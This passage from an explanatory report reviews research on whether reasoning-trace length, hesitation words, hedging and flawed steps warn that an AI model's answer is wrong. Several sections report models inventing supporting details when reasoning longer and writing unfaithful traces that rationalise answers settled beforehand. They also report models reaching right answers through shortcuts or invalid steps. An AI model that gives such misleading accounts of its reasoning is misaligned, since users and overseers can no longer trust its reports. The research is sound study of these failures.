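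A missing trace can be a warning too. Another of Singal's models, InternVL3-8B, wrote a trace for only half of the photograph questions. When it skipped the trace, 13.1% of its "yes" answers were wrong, compared with 6.0% when it wrote one. A user who took a short trace as a sign of a correct answer would have trusted the less reliable answers. The model gave only 40 wrong "yes" answers, so the size of the difference between the two rates is uncertain.

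### Effort settings

A setting for how much the model thinks, such as ChatGPT's slider, changes the length of a trace without changing the question. In the mathematics results, turning reasoning on made output longer and answers more accurate, the reverse of the usual relationship between length and error. When Althoubi ran Qwen3-32B on AIME, turning on its thinking mode raised average output from 3,124 to 14,535 tokens and accuracy from 23% to 76%.

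Within either mode, longer answers are more likely to be wrong, but the mode that produces longer answers is far more likely to be right. A user who trusts a long trace less than the same model's short answer in the other mode will therefore draw the wrong conclusion.

Raising a model's reasoning effort further often makes its trace longer with little benefit, at least on factual questions. Zhao, Hooi and Ng (2025), in *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet*, tested 14 reasoning models on three sets of factual questions. The models had no search tool, so they had to rely on what they had learned in training.

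Zhao and colleagues lengthened the reasoning by raising the effort setting, giving the model a larger token budget, or, for some open models, adding the word "Wait" whenever the model was about to stop. OpenAI's o4-mini wrote more than eight times as many reasoning tokens at higher effort, but its accuracy hardly changed.

Extra reasoning sometimes led to more wrong answers. On SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, GPT-5 mini's share of wrong answers rose by more than 15 percentage points as its reasoning grew from 300 to 3,300 tokens. For gpt-oss-20b, the share rose by 25 points.

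Most of the new errors came from questions the models had previously declined to answer. Zhao and colleagues had told most of the models, including gpt-oss-20b, to answer only when sure and otherwise say "I don't know". When they raised gpt-oss-20b's reasoning effort, 95% of its new wrong answers on SimpleQA were to questions it had not attempted at the lower setting. On those questions, the user got a false answer instead of an explicit warning.

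In one example, gpt-oss-20b was asked about an honour from AAAI, a scientific society for AI. At low effort, it considered a few possible answers and then declined to answer. At high effort, it went from "maybe in 2005" to being fairly sure of 2005, which was wrong, and supported the date with invented details.

In other traces, too, the model wrote the wrong answer early and kept returning to it. On SimpleQA, gpt-oss-20b's wrong answer first appeared an average of 46% of the way through its traces at low effort and 17% of the way through at high effort. Most of a long trace of this kind comes after the model has written the wrong answer, though the trace may look like a thorough search.

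More reasoning sometimes reduces errors. Grok-3 mini gave fewer wrong answers at higher effort, mostly because it declined to answer more often. On a benchmark of hard-to-find information, when GPT-5 mini could search, more reasoning raised its accuracy from 41.2% to 53.0% and cut its share of wrong answers from 16.6% to 8.0%. Without search, accuracy stayed the same and wrong answers increased by more than 10 percentage points.

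Zhao and colleagues give a mathematical argument for why reasoning alone can't supply a missing fact. It uses mutual information, which measures how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. A trace written without outside sources comes entirely from the trained model, so the final answer can't hold more information about the truth than the model does.

Fano's inequality turns this limit into a minimum error rate. If there are m equally likely candidate answers and the model has information I about the right one, the chance of error is at least 1 − (I + log 2)/log m. If the model has no information about a fact with 1,000 possible answers, that minimum is about 90%, however long the trace. The assumption that all candidates are equally likely suits arbitrary facts such as birthdays better than facts that a model could work out.

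This experiment changed the effort setting on the same questions rather than comparing long and short traces at one setting, so it does not contradict the AUROC of 0.81 that Devic and colleagues found on TriviaQA. At a fixed setting, a long trace on a factual question can still be a sign that the answer is wrong. But raising the setting makes traces longer whether or not the question is harder, so a user can no longer judge what counts as long from traces at the old setting.

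### Training that rewards brevity

Developers can also shorten traces by retraining the model. Yi and colleagues trained their larger model to be briefer, which cut its average output on AMC from 7,414 to 2,580 tokens. A 5,000-token response was below average before the retraining and nearly twice the average afterwards. A user who still compared responses with the old average would not notice that 5,000 tokens had become long for that model.

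It is harder to say whether brevity training weakens the cue itself. It might in one respect, because the reward that Yi and colleagues used draws every attempt in a group, right or wrong, towards the length of the shortest right one. This should narrow the gap in length between right and wrong attempts.

But when every attempt in a group is wrong, the target is the group's average length, so the reward does not push those traces to become shorter overall. The training might reduce the difference in length between attempts at the same problem while leaving long traces on problems that the model can't solve. This is only a prediction from the reward formula. Yi and colleagues measured the gaps of more than 5,000 tokens between right and wrong attempts in the models before retraining.

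Devic and colleagues ran the closest experimental test, examining a training method that may encourage long wrong answers. GRPO, a common form of reinforcement learning for reasoning models, divides the reward or penalty for each response by its length, so a longer wrong response receives a weaker penalty per token. A variant, Dr. GRPO, removes this division. Devic and colleagues trained the same 7-billion-parameter model with each method on mathematics problems, then tested both versions on ten other datasets.

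The average AUROC for predicting wrong answers from length was 0.558 before training, 0.585 after GRPO and 0.591 after Dr. GRPO. The signal was weak under both methods, but it did not depend on GRPO's incentive to write long wrong answers. On TriviaQA, wrong responses were longer than right ones by an average of about 2,050 characters after GRPO and about 310 after Dr. GRPO, yet the AUROC was higher after Dr. GRPO (0.683 vs. 0.643).

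A few extremely long wrong responses can make wrong responses much longer on average without helping users judge an ordinary one. After GRPO, the median wrong response was only about 200 characters longer than the median right one. Training that removes the extreme cases could shrink the average gap without making length a worse guide to whether a single answer is wrong. Dr. GRPO does not reward short responses, so this experiment can't show what a direct penalty on length would do.

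Length can be a strong sign of a wrong answer even in models that write little. On MATH-500, the two Gemma models Althoubi tested averaged fewer than 900 tokens, and length had AUROCs of 0.893 and 0.929. The two Olmo reasoning models averaged more than 5,000 tokens, with AUROCs of 0.857 and 0.897. Short outputs evidently can vary enough in length to separate right answers from wrong ones. But these Gemma models were not made brief by a penalty on long reasoning, so the result may not apply to models that were.

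## Do hesitation and backtracking mark wrong answers?

Models use more hesitation words in traces that end in wrong answers, but the difference is seldom large enough to judge a single answer. In mathematics, the difference may be mostly because those traces are longer. Researchers usually measure hesitation by counting words such as "wait", "might" and "alternatively". These words serve different purposes, and some of them appear just as an answer is becoming more reliable.

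### Doubt, rechecking and a change of course

A model may write words of doubt because it can't settle a fact, as in this invented trace:

> The question asks when the bridge opened. I think it was 1894, but it might have been 1896. I'm not sure. I'll say 1894.

It may also hesitate while rechecking a step that was already right:

> 15% of 240 is 36. Wait, let me check. 10% is 24 and 5% is 12, and 24 + 12 = 36. Yes, 36.

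Or the hesitation may introduce a real change of course:

> The train covers 120 km in 2 hours, so its speed is 60 km/h. Wait, the 2 hours include a half-hour stop, and the question asks for the speed while moving. 120 / 1.5 = 80, so 80 km/h.

The bridge date is a guess, so a reader has good reason to distrust it. The recheck confirms the percentage by another route, and the change of course replaces a wrong speed with the right one. A reader who distrusts every trace with hesitation in it would wrongly doubt these two answers as well. A program that counts hedge markers makes the same mistake, because all three traces contain them.

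### Hesitation in wrong traces

In *Oops, Wait*, Hwang, Heo and colleagues (2026) studied the words that open new paragraphs in a trace. For each word, they averaged the probability that the model assigned to it at the start of every paragraph in a trace, then compared these averages between traces that ended in right and wrong answers. Their models included R1-32B, which DeepSeek trained on R1's traces, and Alibaba's QwQ-32B.

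In R1-32B, the average probability of "Wait" was 15.4% in traces with right answers and 25.8% in traces with wrong ones. The table gives the averages for five other words.

| Opening word | R1-32B, right | R1-32B, wrong | QwQ-32B, right | QwQ-32B, wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alternatively | 3.7% | 9.0% | 7.8% | 17.8% |
| If | 0.6% | 1.0% | 0.6% | 1.2% |
| Therefore | 4.1% | 1.6% | 7.6% | 3.6% |
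| First | 2.5% | 0.8% | 3.0% | 1.5% |
| The | 5.0% | 3.1% | 5.5% | 8.5% |

Words that introduce an alternative are associated with wrong answers, and words that draw a conclusion with right ones. But one paragraph that opens with "Wait" is weak evidence of an error. A randomly chosen paragraph is about 1.7 times as likely to open that way in a wrong R1-32B trace as in a right one. If the model is wrong on 20% of questions, seeing one such paragraph raises the chance of an error to about 29%.

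Averaging over paragraphs keeps a long trace from scoring higher just because it has more of them. However, the right and wrong traces come from different problems, so harder problems could be causing both the hesitation and the errors.

Some associations between wording and correctness also depend on how developers trained the model. Paragraphs that open with "The" are associated with right answers in R1-32B and wrong ones in QwQ-32B, although both models probably started from the same base model. The associations were similar in versions of R1 with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters, and Hwang and colleagues conclude that they depend more on training than on size.

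In a study of human and model reasoning, Wang counted hedge markers such as "wait", "actually", "hmm" and "let me reconsider". On the H-ARC grid puzzles, wrong traces had 0.43 more markers per 1,000 characters than right ones after Wang adjusted for trace length, puzzle and model. That is about 17 extra markers in a trace of 40,000 characters, or roughly 10,000 tokens. A reader could notice them only by knowing how many the model usually writes.

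A warning would also have helped little on these puzzles. The four models with the most complete data failed 80% to 95% of them, so a user would have been right to distrust every answer.

On Cortes, the relational reasoning task, wrong traces stood out for their repetition and narrower vocabulary. The proportion of distinct words was 4.1 percentage points lower in wrong traces than in comparable right ones. Each model made only a few errors on Cortes, so this comparison is less certain. Even so, the results on the two tasks suggest that wrong traces do not always contain expressions of doubt.

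### Hesitation as a stand-in for length

Longer traces contain more of every common word. Suppose a model writes "wait" about once every 500 tokens, whether or not its reasoning is going well. A 2,000-token trace will contain about 4, and a 10,000-token trace about 20. If traces that end in wrong answers are longer, a count of "wait" will separate right from wrong answers, but only because it roughly tracks length.

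Althoubi argues that trace length explains why hedge counts predict errors. For Qwen3-8B on MATH-500, a count of words such as "maybe", "wait" and "perhaps" predicted errors with an AUROC of 0.807. When Althoubi removed the part of the count that length could predict, the AUROC fell to 0.474, slightly worse than chance.

Dividing the count by the trace's length gave a less severe result, an AUROC of 0.611, which is well below the raw count's but still above chance. Division may not fully remove the effect of length, because long traces may also have more hedges per token, or a little of the signal may be real. These figures are for one model on one mathematics benchmark, so they can't settle which explanation is right.

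Devic and colleagues found that counting a few common "forking" words predicted errors about as well as trace length did. Althoubi points out that, in their data, length had a correlation above 0.8 with the count of the 50 tokens at which the models' probabilities were most spread out. The count and the length were therefore largely the same measurement.

The difference in hedging that Wang found remained after adjusting for length, so length doesn't explain all of it. But Wang pooled several models on visual puzzles, while Althoubi tested one model on mathematics. Most likely, hesitation adds little to length as a sign of error, and how much it adds depends on the task.

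On mathematics problems, a user who already knows the number of reasoning tokens may learn almost nothing about whether the answer is wrong by also counting the word "wait". A reasoning summary that leaves out the hesitation may therefore lose little of the statistical signal, as long as the user can still see how long the full reasoning was.

### Where models get the word "wait"

How often a model writes "wait" depends largely on the text it learned from. Kou, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited, Not Invented*, examined 18 cases in which developers of open models had applied reinforcement learning directly to a base model (one trained only to predict text) that hardly ever wrote "wait". The word stayed nearly absent in 17 of them, although accuracy on MATH-500 rose by a median of 42.9 percentage points across all 18.

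By contrast, 13 of 14 models began using "wait" after training on written reasoning traces. A model can therefore learn to solve hard problems without writing the word, and its absence doesn't mean that the model has high confidence in its answer.

Models use hesitation words at very different rates. On mathematics problems, gpt-oss-120b wrote "wait" 0.4 to 0.8 times per 1,000 tokens, depending on its effort setting, while QwQ-32B wrote it 4.4 times. OpenReasoning-Nemotron-7B wrote it 0.2 times, and used "but" 98 times and "perhaps" 28 times per 1,000 tokens. A reader used to QwQ-32B might think gpt-oss-120b is very confident, when the difference could be in vocabulary.

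Reinforcement learning can make a model that already uses the word "wait" use it more often. Kou and colleagues tracked OLMo-3, a fully open 7-billion-parameter model, during RL-Zero training, which applies reinforcement learning directly to the base model. Its use of "wait" rose from about 5 to about 13 times per 1,000 tokens, while its accuracy on MATH-500 rose from 52% to 85%.

The number of times "wait" appears in a trace can rise while the answer stays correct. Three versions of OLMo-3, from the beginning, middle and end of this training, all solved the same problem with traces of roughly similar length. "Wait" appeared 10 times in the earliest version's trace, 16 times in the middle one's and 36 times in the last one's. Some of the later uses only restated a value that was already right, as in "Wait, 2 is 2/1."

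The rate also depends on how the operator runs the model. Kou and colleagues lowered the temperature, which controls how randomly a model chooses its next token, from 1.0 to 0.6. At 0.6, the fully trained OLMo-3 wrote "wait" 76.5 times per 1,000 tokens, and 29% of its responses reached the length limit.

### "Wait" after an error in the working

Kou and colleagues tested whether "wait" follows mistakes. They copied the opening steps of a correct solution and planted one arithmetic error in the copy. They then had the model continue both versions and recorded whether "wait" or another revision marker appeared within two sentences.

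A marker counts as a hit after an error and as a false alarm after a correct step, so researchers can calculate sensitivity (d-prime) and the index c as they do for human judges. A lower c means the model writes the marker more readily. These are the figures for "wait" alone in OLMo-3, before and after RL-Zero.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| "Wait" after a planted error | 47.1% | 73.7% |
| "Wait" after a correct step | 19.9% | 25.4% |
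| Sensitivity (d-prime) | 0.77 | 1.29 |
| Readiness (c) | 0.46 | 0.01 |

Reinforcement learning strengthened the link between revision markers and errors, but it also made the model write the markers more often after correct steps. For all the markers together, sensitivity rose from 0.57 to 1.09 and c fell from 0.11 to −0.24. Kou and colleagues had predicted that the link would weaken, and they report that the prediction failed.

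Even with the stronger link, most uses of "wait" are false alarms when errors are rare. If one step in ten contains an error, the figures in the table imply that 21% of uses of "wait" before the training, and 24% after it, would follow an error.

An error in a step also does not always make the final answer wrong. A "wait" that leads the model to find and correct a mistake makes the answer more reliable. The planted errors most likely to damage the final answer are those the model passes over. After training, about a quarter of the planted errors had no "wait" within two sentences, so a reader who looks only for hesitation would miss them.

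Sensitivity changed much less when developers trained OLMo-3 on worked examples before applying reinforcement learning. It rose from 0.82 to 1.02 in the 7-billion-parameter version and fell from 0.97 to 0.86 in the 32-billion-parameter version. The test covers only planted arithmetic errors, which are easier to notice than a misread question or a misremembered fact.

Kou and colleagues also found that the share of markers followed by a revision fell from 51.0% before RL-Zero to 42.0% after it. They counted a sentence as a revision if it changed an earlier value, rejected an earlier statement or restarted the derivation. At face value, these results suggest that the markers became better signs of an error but less likely to lead to a revision.

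The fall in revisions is much less certain than the rise in sensitivity, because it relies on labels from another language model. Kou and colleagues checked that model's labels against those of ten annotators with doctoral-level training, who labelled 60 sentences without knowing the model's labels. On those sentences, revisions fell from 26.0% to 12.9% over the training according to the model's labels, but rose from 1.3% to 15.9% according to the annotators'. Kou and colleagues therefore do not treat the weaker link with revision as an established finding.

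The disagreement also shows how hard it is to tell routine rechecking from a real change of course. Another language model agreed with the panel on the direction of the trend, but a set of fixed rules agreed only weakly with the panel's labels. A chat user skimming a long trace has the same difficulty, usually with less time and expertise than the panel.

### Hesitation after the answer has settled

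Much of the hesitation in a trace may come after the model has settled on its answer. Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, located the point where the model settles in traces from gpt-oss-20b, Qwen3-14B and a 26-billion-parameter Gemma 4 model. They cut each trace after its first sentence, then after its second, and so on, each time forcing the model to answer immediately and recording the probability it gave to that answer.

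This probability, a measure of the model's confidence, usually jumped at one sentence rather than rising steadily. In 3,119 traces from gpt-oss-20b, the largest rise from a single sentence was typically 4.6 times the next largest. Scalena and colleagues call the sentence with the largest rise the commitment boundary. The Gemma model often reached it after 13% to 23% of its trace, while gpt-oss-20b reached it after 43% to 68%.

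After the boundary, the traces still contained frequent hedging and rechecking, but the forced answer hardly changed. Scalena and colleagues tested this by altering numbers in gpt-oss-20b's traces on AIME problems. The model kept its answer in 61% of runs when they changed 20% of the numbers before the boundary and cut the trace there, and in 95% when they changed 20% of the numbers after the boundary in the full trace.

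Later reasoning did have some effect. Altering half of the numbers after the boundary changed the model's answer in 28% of runs. But that edit would be drastic for any reader, and the same edit before the boundary changed 73% of answers.

Scalena and colleagues kept only traces in which the reasoning had greatly raised the model's confidence in the correct answer, so their results mostly describe successful attempts. Much of the late hesitation must therefore have accompanied right answers, which makes it more misleading as a warning. But the study can't show whether wrong attempts settle in the same way, or whether they hesitate earlier or later.

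Hwang and colleagues found a similar jump when they tracked the probability of the correct answer through a trace. They call a "wait" before the jump a "rethink", which tends to extend or reconsider the reasoning, as in "Wait, but actually...". A "wait" after the jump is a "recall", which rechecks a decision the model has already made. The invented train and percentage traces follow the same pattern.

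A user can't see the jump, however. Researchers find it by stopping the model many times and forcing an answer, and Hwang and colleagues also need to know the correct answer. Position in the trace is a poor guide to the jump, because the Gemma model and gpt-oss-20b settle at very different points. The wording is a better guide when it states a new value or a new reading of the question, but "Wait, let me check" could come before or after the jump.

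Some backtracking reflects a real change of answer. Before the boundary, gpt-oss-20b often became confident in an answer that it later abandoned. On MATH-500, traces with at least one such temporary answer averaged 688 tokens, compared with 306 for those that went straight to the final one. Most of the temporary answers recurred when the model tried the same problem again. This suggests that particular problems tend to lead the model to particular mistakes, and that it often gets past them by backtracking.

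### Backtracking and stated confidence

Backtracking may help users who ask a model how sure it is, even if they don't read the trace. Yoon and colleagues argue in *Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence* (2025) that exploring alternatives and backtracking make a model's stated confidence more accurate. The usual test is calibration. A model is well calibrated if, for example, about 80% of the answers it calls 80% certain are right.

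Good calibration is compatible with the evidence that backtracking goes with errors. For example, a model might backtrack on 40 of 100 questions and get 24 of those right, while getting 54 of the other 60 right. Its error rate would be 40% when it backtracks and 10% when it doesn't. If it states 60% confidence in the first group and 90% in the second, its confidence is perfectly calibrated, and the backtracking may be why it states lower confidence in the first group.

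Stated confidence can warn of wrong answers only if it is lower for them than for right ones, and calibration doesn't guarantee that. The same model got 78 of the 100 answers right, so it would also be calibrated if it claimed 78% confidence in every answer, but that wouldn't help a user find the 22 wrong ones.

Hwang and colleagues provide some support for the link between hesitation and stated confidence. They asked models to rate their own confidence and compared the ratings with the probability of words in the traces that go with right answers minus that of words that go with wrong ones. The correlation ranged from 0.80 to 0.99 across four models. Models tended to report higher confidence when their traces leaned towards "therefore" and away from "wait".

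These correlations are suspiciously strong for individual traces. The rank correlation was exactly 1 for two models, which suggests that it was calculated across a few groups of traces at different confidence levels. Such a result supports a link on average, but doesn't show that a model's confidence in one answer accurately reflects the hesitation in its trace.

Some evidence points the other way. Althoubi cites a finding by Fu and colleagues (2026) that writing out reasoning raises a model's confidence more when its answer is wrong than when it is right. Althoubi also cites Mei and colleagues (2025), who found that reasoning models become more overconfident as they reason more deeply.

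Althoubi fitted a formula that predicted correctness from six signals, including the probability a model assigns to its answer as it writes it, which is different from the confidence it states. For Qwen3-8B, a high probability counted in favour of the answer with thinking mode off and against it with thinking mode on. For Qwen3-32B, it counted against the answer in both modes.

Althoubi suggests that a long trace commits the model to an answer before the model writes it down, so the final probability measures how firmly the model has committed and is a weaker sign of whether the answer is right. This fits the early commitment that Scalena and colleagues found. Confidence could still be a useful warning if the model forms it from its exploration, but not if it only reflects commitment.

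### Doubt in the final answer

Many users never open the trace, so the only hesitation they see is in the answer itself. In *Wrong with Confidence*, Sadi, Tasin and colleagues (2026) tested how well that hesitation warns of wrong answers, using five open-weight models and 142 factual questions. Each question had a complete version and a version missing a key detail, so a question about the tribe that Geronimo led became "Of which tribe was this chief?"

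Two raters split the answers and classified them by their wording, and both scored a shared sample. An answer counted as hedged if it contained phrases such as "I think" or "might". Plain statements and mild qualifications such as "likely" did not count. The researchers measured the hedging an ordinary user would see and did not ask the models for their confidence.

Of the wrong answers, 75.3% had no hedge. The share ranged from 60.8% for Gemma 4 31B to 82.5% for Nemotron 3 Super. Models hedged more often when they were wrong (24.7% of answers) than when they were right (11.1%), but the wording predicted errors with an AUROC of only 0.56.

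Hedges were a fairly useful warning, since 64.0% of hedged answers were wrong, compared with 40.2% of unhedged ones. But only about one in six answers had a hedge, so a user who checked only the hedged answers would have missed three-quarters of the errors.

Models asked for clarification or declined to answer on 33.7% of the questions with missing details. When they did answer these questions, their error rate was 52.0%, compared with 39.1% for complete questions. Yet 27.3% of their wrong answers to incomplete questions contained a hedge, compared with 22.3% for complete ones, a difference within the range of chance. Only 27 of the 471 answers to incomplete questions stated which person or thing the model had assumed, or noted that something was missing.

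These results may understate how well hedging can mark wrong answers. Sadi and colleagues told the models to answer accurately and concisely, which may have discouraged qualifications. The raters also agreed poorly on hedging at first and rescored it after rereading their definitions.

The AUROC of 0.56 is much lower than the 0.807 that Althoubi found for hedges in traces, but the gap doesn't show that traces reveal uncertainty better than answers do. The 0.56 comes from short factual questions and the 0.807 from mathematics, where counting hedges works mostly because the count tracks length. Sadi and colleagues also turned reasoning off or ran it at its lowest setting, so there was little or no trace to compare with the answer.

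A trace can still contain doubt that the answer leaves out. In the example from Zhao and colleagues, gpt-oss-20b's trace began with "maybe in 2005" and later used fairly confident wording about that year without any new evidence. A reader could see from the trace that the date had started as a guess.

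## Does a flaw in the reasoning mean the answer is wrong?

A flaw in the reasoning makes a wrong answer much more likely, but models also reach right answers through faulty steps. In the most tightly controlled test, about two-thirds of answers with flawed traces were wrong. In that test, a program checked each step against exactly what it should contain. A user reading a trace will miss many flaws, and some traces contain sensible reasons that had little to do with how the model chose its answer.

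### Valid traces and faithful traces

A trace is valid if its logic and arithmetic are sound, and faithful if it describes what actually led the model to its answer. A trace can have either property without the other.

Suppose a user asks for the area of a 12-by-15-foot room and mentions that the builder said 180 square feet. The model copies the builder's figure and then writes "12 × 15 = 180". The trace is valid but unfaithful, because the model didn't use the multiplication to get its answer.

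Suppose a model's trace simplifies 16/64 to 1/4 by crossing out the 6 in both numbers. If the model really got its answer that way, the trace is faithful, but the step is invalid. The answer is right by luck, and the same method would wrongly turn 26/64 into 2/4.

A user who only wants the right answer needs a valid trace more than a faithful one, since 12 × 15 is 180 whether or not the model did the multiplication. But an unfaithful trace can hide a source of error. If the builder had been wrong, the model might have written plausible working for the wrong figure.

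Rewarding a model only for right answers does not reliably make its answers depend on its reasoning trace, or make the trace sufficient on its own to reach the answer. Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, trained a 3-billion-parameter model this way on 40 tasks. They cut the trace short to measure how much the model's answer depended on it, and found that this dependence fell on 19 tasks. On 17 tasks, a second model became less likely to reach the same answer from the trace alone as from the trace and the question together. Both measures improved, with no loss of accuracy, when the researchers rewarded them directly.

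### Invalid traces in checkable school mathematics

Researchers can't easily check ordinary traces with a program, because the steps are written in free prose. *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (Puduppully, Iyer and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem by using iGSM, a set of artificial school math problems whose generator records which quantities each step needs.

In one problem, each manatee has 18 ilea (a part of the gut), and a salt marsh has 3 more manatees than each manatee has ilea, which makes 21. Each manatee also has as many salivary glands as the marsh has manatees, so 21 again. The question is how many organs the marsh has. All arithmetic wraps around at 23, so each manatee's 21 + 18 = 39 organs become 16, and the marsh's total of 21 × 16 = 336 becomes 14.

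The checking program tests whether each step uses the right quantities, defines them before using them and gets the arithmetic right. It also tests whether the trace ends with the quantity the question asks for. Puduppully and colleagues trained a very small model, with 124 million parameters, on valid traces for problems of up to 15 operations. They tested it on 4,096 problems at each of several lengths, some longer than any in training. The last two rows of the table are calculated from the counts they report.

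| | 15 operations | 20 operations | 23 operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers that were right | 98.8% | 83.3% | 58.0% |
| Right answers with an invalid trace | 0.5% | 7.5% | 31.6% |
| Answers wrong when the trace was invalid | 59% | 68% | 68% |
| Answers wrong when the trace was valid | 0.5% | 4% | 6% |

On the hardest problems, 31.6% of right answers had invalid traces. An invalid trace was still a strong warning, since 68% of answers with one were wrong, compared with 6% of answers with a valid trace. Rejecting every answer with an invalid trace would have removed 94% of the wrong answers, along with 31.6% of the right ones.

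Many errors didn't change the answer, but only by coincidence. In one problem, the model added 7 to the number of an owl's cells instead of the number of its organs. Both numbers were 0, so the result was the same. In other problems, a later multiplication by zero removed the error's effect. Such coincidences are common when every quantity is one of only 23 values, so errors in ordinary arithmetic would probably change the answer more often.

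Other flaws were hard to see. On the hardest problems, just over half of the invalid traces that ended in correct answers passed every check of form and arithmetic. They failed only when the program compared them with the problem, usually because a step used the wrong quantity. A reader who only redid the arithmetic would have missed these flaws.

Most of the valid traces that led to wrong answers passed because the program tests which quantities a step uses but not how the step combines them. In one case, the model multiplied the number of crocodiles by the bones of a lizard. At 20 operations, 124 of the 132 wrong answers with valid traces were of this kind.

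A flaw can also be useless as a warning if it appears in traces that lead to right answers too. Puduppully and colleagues trained another model on traces with scrambled opening sentences. This model learned to write the scrambled text, so none of its traces was valid, but it was about as accurate as the first model at every length.

Puduppully and colleagues warn against extrapolating directly from these small models and synthetic problems to frontier systems. They measured whether the traces were valid, not whether they were faithful. Accuracy on the hardest problems differed by about ten percentage points between two training runs, although the share of right answers with valid traces was 68% in both.

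### Unsound working in larger models

Larger models also reach right answers through flawed reasoning. *Curing Miracle Steps in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards* (2025) reports a test on 32 mathematics questions. GPT-5 reached 4 of its 29 right answers through flawed reasoning, and o4-mini did so for 12 of its 25. The researchers chose questions on which a weaker model's right answers had all come from flawed reasoning, so these rates are not typical.

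Ren, Zhai and colleagues (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Method*, looked for a broader kind of fault in models' written solutions to scientific problems. They checked whether the model derived its answer or relied on a shortcut, such as guessing a formula or searching through numbers. Between 8.2% and 44.1% of frontier models' right answers relied on shortcuts. These figures are probably underestimates, because the automatic judge found only 61% of the shortcuts that experts had identified in a sample of 300 solutions.

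In these results, shortcuts were almost as common in right answers as in wrong ones. GPT-5.5 used them in 21% of its right answers and, judging from its overall rate, about 23% of its wrong ones. For Kimi-K3, the figures are 11% and about 13%.

One reason may be that some shortcuts are dependable. One problem asks for the six consecutive primes whose product is a given 32-digit number. A model estimated their size from the number's sixth root, tested nearby odd numbers for primality and multiplied groups of primes until a product matched. Ren and colleagues count this as a shortcut because it avoids the number theory that the problem is meant to test. But a whole number has only one prime factorisation, so the match proves the answer is correct.

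### Plausible reasons for opposite conclusions

An unfaithful trace may contain no flaw that a reader would notice. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues, 2026) looked for unfaithful traces on ordinary prompts, whereas earlier studies had usually planted a hint in the prompt and checked whether the model mentioned it.

Arcuschin and colleagues wrote 4,834 pairs of yes-or-no questions. Each pair compares the same two things in opposite order, so the right answer is yes to one question and no to the other. Fifteen models each answered every question ten times. A pair counted as unfaithful if both the model was far more accurate on one question than the other and its errors matched a general leaning towards yes or no on questions of that type.

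In one pair, Gemini 2.5 Flash was asked whether the Ajay River in India is south of Salar de Arizaro, a salt flat in Argentina. It reasoned that India is in the northern hemisphere and Argentina in the southern, and correctly answered no. Asked whether the salt flat is south of the river, it argued that "south of" means little for places on different continents, and wrongly answered no again. It gave this wrong answer in 126 of 200 attempts. A user who asked only the second question would see a calm argument that included true facts.

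The rate of unfaithful pairs ranged from 13.5% for GPT-4o-mini to 0.04% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet with a small reasoning budget, and was 0.37% for DeepSeek R1. These models date from 2024 and 2025, so current models may have different rates.

Users could not have spotted unfaithful reasoning by its length, since the correlation between the two was almost zero (0.009). A larger reasoning budget made Claude 3.7 Sonnet slightly less faithful. With a budget of 1,024 tokens, it declined to answer 27% of the questions at least once. With 64,000 tokens, this fell to 6.5%, and the model sometimes invented reasons for answering yes or no. Zhao and colleagues found the same tendency on factual questions.

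Arcuschin and colleagues think the models often settle on an answer first and then find reasons for it, but they do not claim to have proved this. Another possible explanation is that changing the order of a question changes which facts a model recalls. This can't explain 18% of the median model's unfaithful pairs, where the facts stayed the same and only the argument changed. In about half of the pairs, only the facts differed, so faulty recall is harder to rule out there.

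They also found hidden gaps in right answers to problems from the Putnam, a hard university mathematics competition. In one answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet without its reasoning mode tried a single example for the exponent 2, which failed, and then claimed that "careful examination" ruled out every exponent from 2 upwards. In a separate chat, the same model judged this step invalid. Such gaps were less common in reasoning models than in the ordinary models from the same developers.

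### Why finding no flaw proves little

Arcuschin and colleagues conclude that traces are often more useful for discounting unreliable answers than for confirming correct ones, although they stress that most traces are faithful. The iGSM results might seem to contradict this, because a valid trace predicted a right answer more reliably than an invalid trace predicted a wrong one. On the hardest problems, 94% of answers with valid traces were right, while 68% of answers with invalid traces were wrong.

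The difference is in how much the reader can check. The iGSM program compares every step with the problem, but someone reading about the release dates of two films may be unable to tell a false date from a true one. If that person finds no flaws, the trace may have none, or the person may have missed them.

Suppose a model gets 80 of 100 answers right. The reasoning traces are flawed for 16 of the 20 wrong answers and 8 of the 80 right ones. One reader finds every flaw, and another finds only a quarter of the flaws in each group.

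| | Finds every flaw | Finds a quarter of the flaws |
|---|---|---|
| Answers where the reader finds a flaw | 24 | 6 |
| Share of those that are wrong | 67% | 67% |
| Answers where the reader finds no flaw | 76 | 94 |
| Share of those that are wrong | 5% | 17% |

When either reader finds a flaw, the answer is wrong two times in three, so a user who finds one has good reason to check the answer another way. But when the second reader finds no flaw, the chance of an error falls only from 20% to 17%. A user who finds no flaw has therefore learned little unless they could check every step.

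### Tracing how the steps connect

To judge whether a flaw matters, a reader may also need to know which later steps depend on it. Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg (2025) tested whether people can identify these dependencies in *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts*. They deleted one sentence at a time from traces by DeepSeek R1 and Qwen3-32B for 15 easy school mathematics problems. They counted a later sentence as dependent on the deleted one if the model then wrote it with a different meaning.

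Eighty people with university degrees each answered 50 questions. For each question, they looked at a marked sentence in a trace and chose which of four earlier sentences it depended on. They also saw how the marked sentence would have begun without the earlier one.

Participants chose correctly 29% of the time, compared with 25% by chance, and nobody reached 50%. A background in science, experience with AI and spending longer on a question made no significant difference to accuracy. On half the questions, at least 50% of participants chose the same option, but only 40% of these majority answers were right. Accuracy was 37.8% on R1's traces and 20.9% on Qwen3's, which is below chance, so readers' intuitions about Qwen3's traces tended to be wrong.

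In one trace, about a man who runs three 60-metre sprints three times a week, the marked sentence was "Each sprint is 60 meters." The right choice was "Hmm, let me break this down step by step," because without that remark the model would have moved on to planning what to find first. A reader might instead pick the earlier sentence that gives the sprint length.

Dependence of this kind concerns what prompts the model to write a sentence, not whether the sentence follows logically. The problem gives the length of a sprint, so a reader could confirm it without knowing why the model mentioned it at that point. The models also solved every problem correctly, so the study did not test whether people notice errors. Its results are evidence against using a trace to reconstruct how a model reached its answer, but much weaker evidence against checking the steps.

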